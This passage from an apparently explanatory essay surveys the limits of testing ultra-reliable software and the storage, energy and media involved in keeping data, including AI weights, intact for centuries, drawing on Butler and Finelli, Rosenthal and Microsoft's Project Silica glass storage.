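Finding and fixing bugs until the failure rate is low enough can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen with every fix. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The bugs that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less.

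### Why tests cannot establish independence

Testing components separately and multiplying their failure rates establishes the system's reliability only if the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that confirming joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. When three programs decide by majority vote, the system fails whenever any two are wrong together, so it fails at least as often as any particular pair fails together. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers must therefore show the same for every pair.

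In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would have less than a 9% chance of revealing a joint failure, and testers who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show that a model of shared failures is wrong, but never that it holds for extremely reliable software.

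Still, showing that a model is wrong can be useful, and near misses make this possible sooner. If five storage sites each lose their data on 0.1% of days and fail independently, two should fail on the same day about once in 274 years, and three about once in 274,000 years. An institution that sees two sites fail together every year knows within a decade that the failures are correlated, long before it loses all five. If it sees no such pairs, it still knows little about causes that would make all five fail at once.

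Systems that act rarely are also easier to test. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing, but one that handles one input a month needs only 16 days, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Many replicas working in parallel could complete the tests for an AI that makes one ruling a day. But Butler and Finelli warn that judging whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. For rulings on new cases, there are also no known correct answers to check against.

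In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back almost twenty years and thought their basic message still held. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but confidence then depended more on whether the test equipment and the expected answers were right. They also denied having set any universal limit, since what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence.

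Evidence that a program seldom fails is different from evidence that it has no faults at all, and the difference matters a great deal over long periods. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 a year has a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting a million. If its builders are instead 99% sure that it contains no design faults, it has at least a 99% chance of avoiding failure from such faults over any period.

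For a very small component, such confidence is reasonable. A majority voter for one bit with five copies has 32 possible inputs, so engineers can check them all. They can't do that for the programs that read the disks, schedule the votes and order replacement parts, where a shared error would most likely start. Mathematical proofs can cover larger programs, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, which may not match the real one. They also complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

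### A petabyte for a century

Rosenthal applies the same reasoning to storage. He asks for a 50% chance that every bit of a petabyte survives a century, and treats bits like radioactive atoms, each with a *half-life*, the time after which it has an even chance of having flipped. If all 8 × 10¹⁵ bits must have an even chance of surviving 100 years together, the half-life has to be

8 × 10¹⁵ × 100 = 8 × 10¹⁷ years

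or about 60 million times the age of the universe. A terabyte kept for 1,000 years with a 99% chance of survival needs almost the same half-life, about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ years.

To test whether a storage system is that good, one could fill 1,000 such systems with a petabyte each, wait a year and read everything back. If the systems only just met the requirement, about seven bits in total would have flipped (Rosenthal's rougher figure is five). The count could easily be three or twelve by chance, so a reliable test would need more data or more time. Rosenthal estimates that even this inadequate test would cost ten times as much as the system the buyer wanted.

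Manufacturers' figures for the average time to data loss are a poor guide to the risk. Sun Microsystems claimed that one of its storage products would run for 2.4 million years on average before losing data, but its terms of sale disclaimed any liability for lost data. Rosenthal shows that such an average is compatible with a high risk of early loss. If three systems out of ten lost data in the first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million, the average would be 2.4 million years, yet a buyer would have a 30% chance of losing data within a year.

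Rosenthal estimates from CERN's measurements of silent corruption that the storage systems of 2007 had a bit half-life of at most about 200 million years, at least a billion times shorter than the one he asks for. Voting among copies could in theory make up the difference. The corruption rate CERN measured is about 7 × 10⁻¹² per bit per day, roughly half the rate Finnveden assumed. At that rate, if errors were independent, three copies with a daily vote would have a half-life of about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ years, nearly 20 times what Rosenthal asks for.

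Rosenthal nonetheless doubts that anyone could achieve the billionfold improvement with an affordable number of copies, because the programs that compare and repair copies have bugs. He cites a study of the algorithms that protect data across groups of disks, which found that every algorithm had flaws that could lose data. Calculations of this kind also leave out operator mistakes and attacks, so a figure like one in ten trillion for five copies of a terabyte is only a lower bound on the risk.

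His pessimism is partly about cost, which matters less for AI weights. He writes that keeping a petabyte on disk cost about $1 million a year in 2008, or $1,000 per terabyte. Even if storage never got cheaper, keeping eleven copies of the weights for 1,000 years would cost about $12 million.

### Energy and upkeep

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to correct errors. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that repairs a flip has to erase the information about where the flip was, about 21 bits per flip at Cluster's rate. For eleven copies of a petabyte, the minimum over a billion years is about 3,000 joules, which an electric kettle uses in a second or two.

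Finding the errors takes far more energy than erasing them. A hard disk that draws 8 watts and reads 250 megabytes a second uses about 4 billionths of a joule per bit, more than a trillion times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Reading all eleven copies of the petabyte every day would take about 4 kilowatts, and reading five copies of a terabyte every day would take about 2 watts.

Checking a full disk may also take longer as capacity grows. Rosenthal explains that a disk's capacity depends on the area of each bit, but its reading speed depends only on the bit's diameter. Halving the diameter lets the disk hold four times as much but read only twice as fast, so a full check takes twice as long.

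Replacing the hardware is the heavier burden. If a disk lasts five years, each copy needs 200 replacements in 1,000 years, and five copies need 1,000. A fingerprint check after each transfer keeps errors from accumulating, and the disks for one set of weights would cost little. But somebody has to keep making disks and swapping them in time. A power cut of a few weeks does little harm, because disks hold their data without electricity. A war or an economic collapse that stopped replacements for half a century could destroy every copy, and having a hundred copies instead of five would make little difference.

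### Storage media that might last

A medium that lasted thousands of years would remove most of this upkeep. According to Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026), tapes and hard disks degrade after a few years or decades, while data written into glass by laser resists moisture, temperature changes and electromagnetic interference.

The paper behind that report, *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, came from Microsoft's Project Silica and appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Very short laser pulses write data in 301 layers inside a glass plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick, which holds 4.8 terabytes. A trillion network weights at two bytes each would fill less than half of the plate. One beam writes 25.6 megabits a second using 10.1 nanojoules per bit, so writing a terabyte takes three and a half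 days and uses about 0.02 kilowatt-hours.

The team also wrote data in borosilicate, a cheaper glass, and estimated from accelerated ageing tests that it would last more than 10,000 years. In such tests, researchers usually heat a sample to speed up its decay, then calculate how long the same decay would take at normal temperatures. For example, if the decay has to overcome an energy barrier of 1 electronvolt, a day at 327 °C is equivalent to almost 700,000 years at 27 °C. For a second kind of decay with a barrier of half an electronvolt, the same day would be equivalent to only 43 years. A process that slowly ruined the data over centuries could therefore go unnoticed in a short test. Ageing tests also don't measure how often people will drop, lose or steal the plates.

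Tadic (2026) told a Library of Congress meeting in March that the makers of six new storage technologies, including film, DNA, glass and ceramics, all promise that their media will last hundreds to thousands of years. Work on two of them began in 2010, yet in her slides she still calls for a new medium that is commercially viable and widely adopted. At the same meeting, Black's *Project Silica* (2026) reported that Microsoft had completed its research phase, which ran from 2017 to 2025. People have long predicted the end of hard disks and tape, but it still hasn't happened (*Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead*, DSHR's Blog, 2025).

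In 2025, Rosenthal warned archivists on DSHR's Blog against the "seductive but impractical idea" that nearly immortal media will solve their problem. He had made a related point in 2010 about "stone" DVDs that supposedly last 1,000 years. Storing a petabyte would take a stack of 200,000 discs, and a lot could go wrong with such a stack in a century. Reliable media would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

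His objection has less force for a file that fits on one plate, and glass has advantages besides long life for preserving an AI's goal. Among its advantages, Black lists that it is immutable and needs no copying or scrubbing. A bad update or faulty repair program that overwrote every disk could not change a plate in a vault, so the institution could restore the original weights from it. The plates would therefore guard against the kind of shared software error that extra disks do not prevent. They would still be useless if nobody could build a machine to read them, or if whoever seized the vaults smashed them all.
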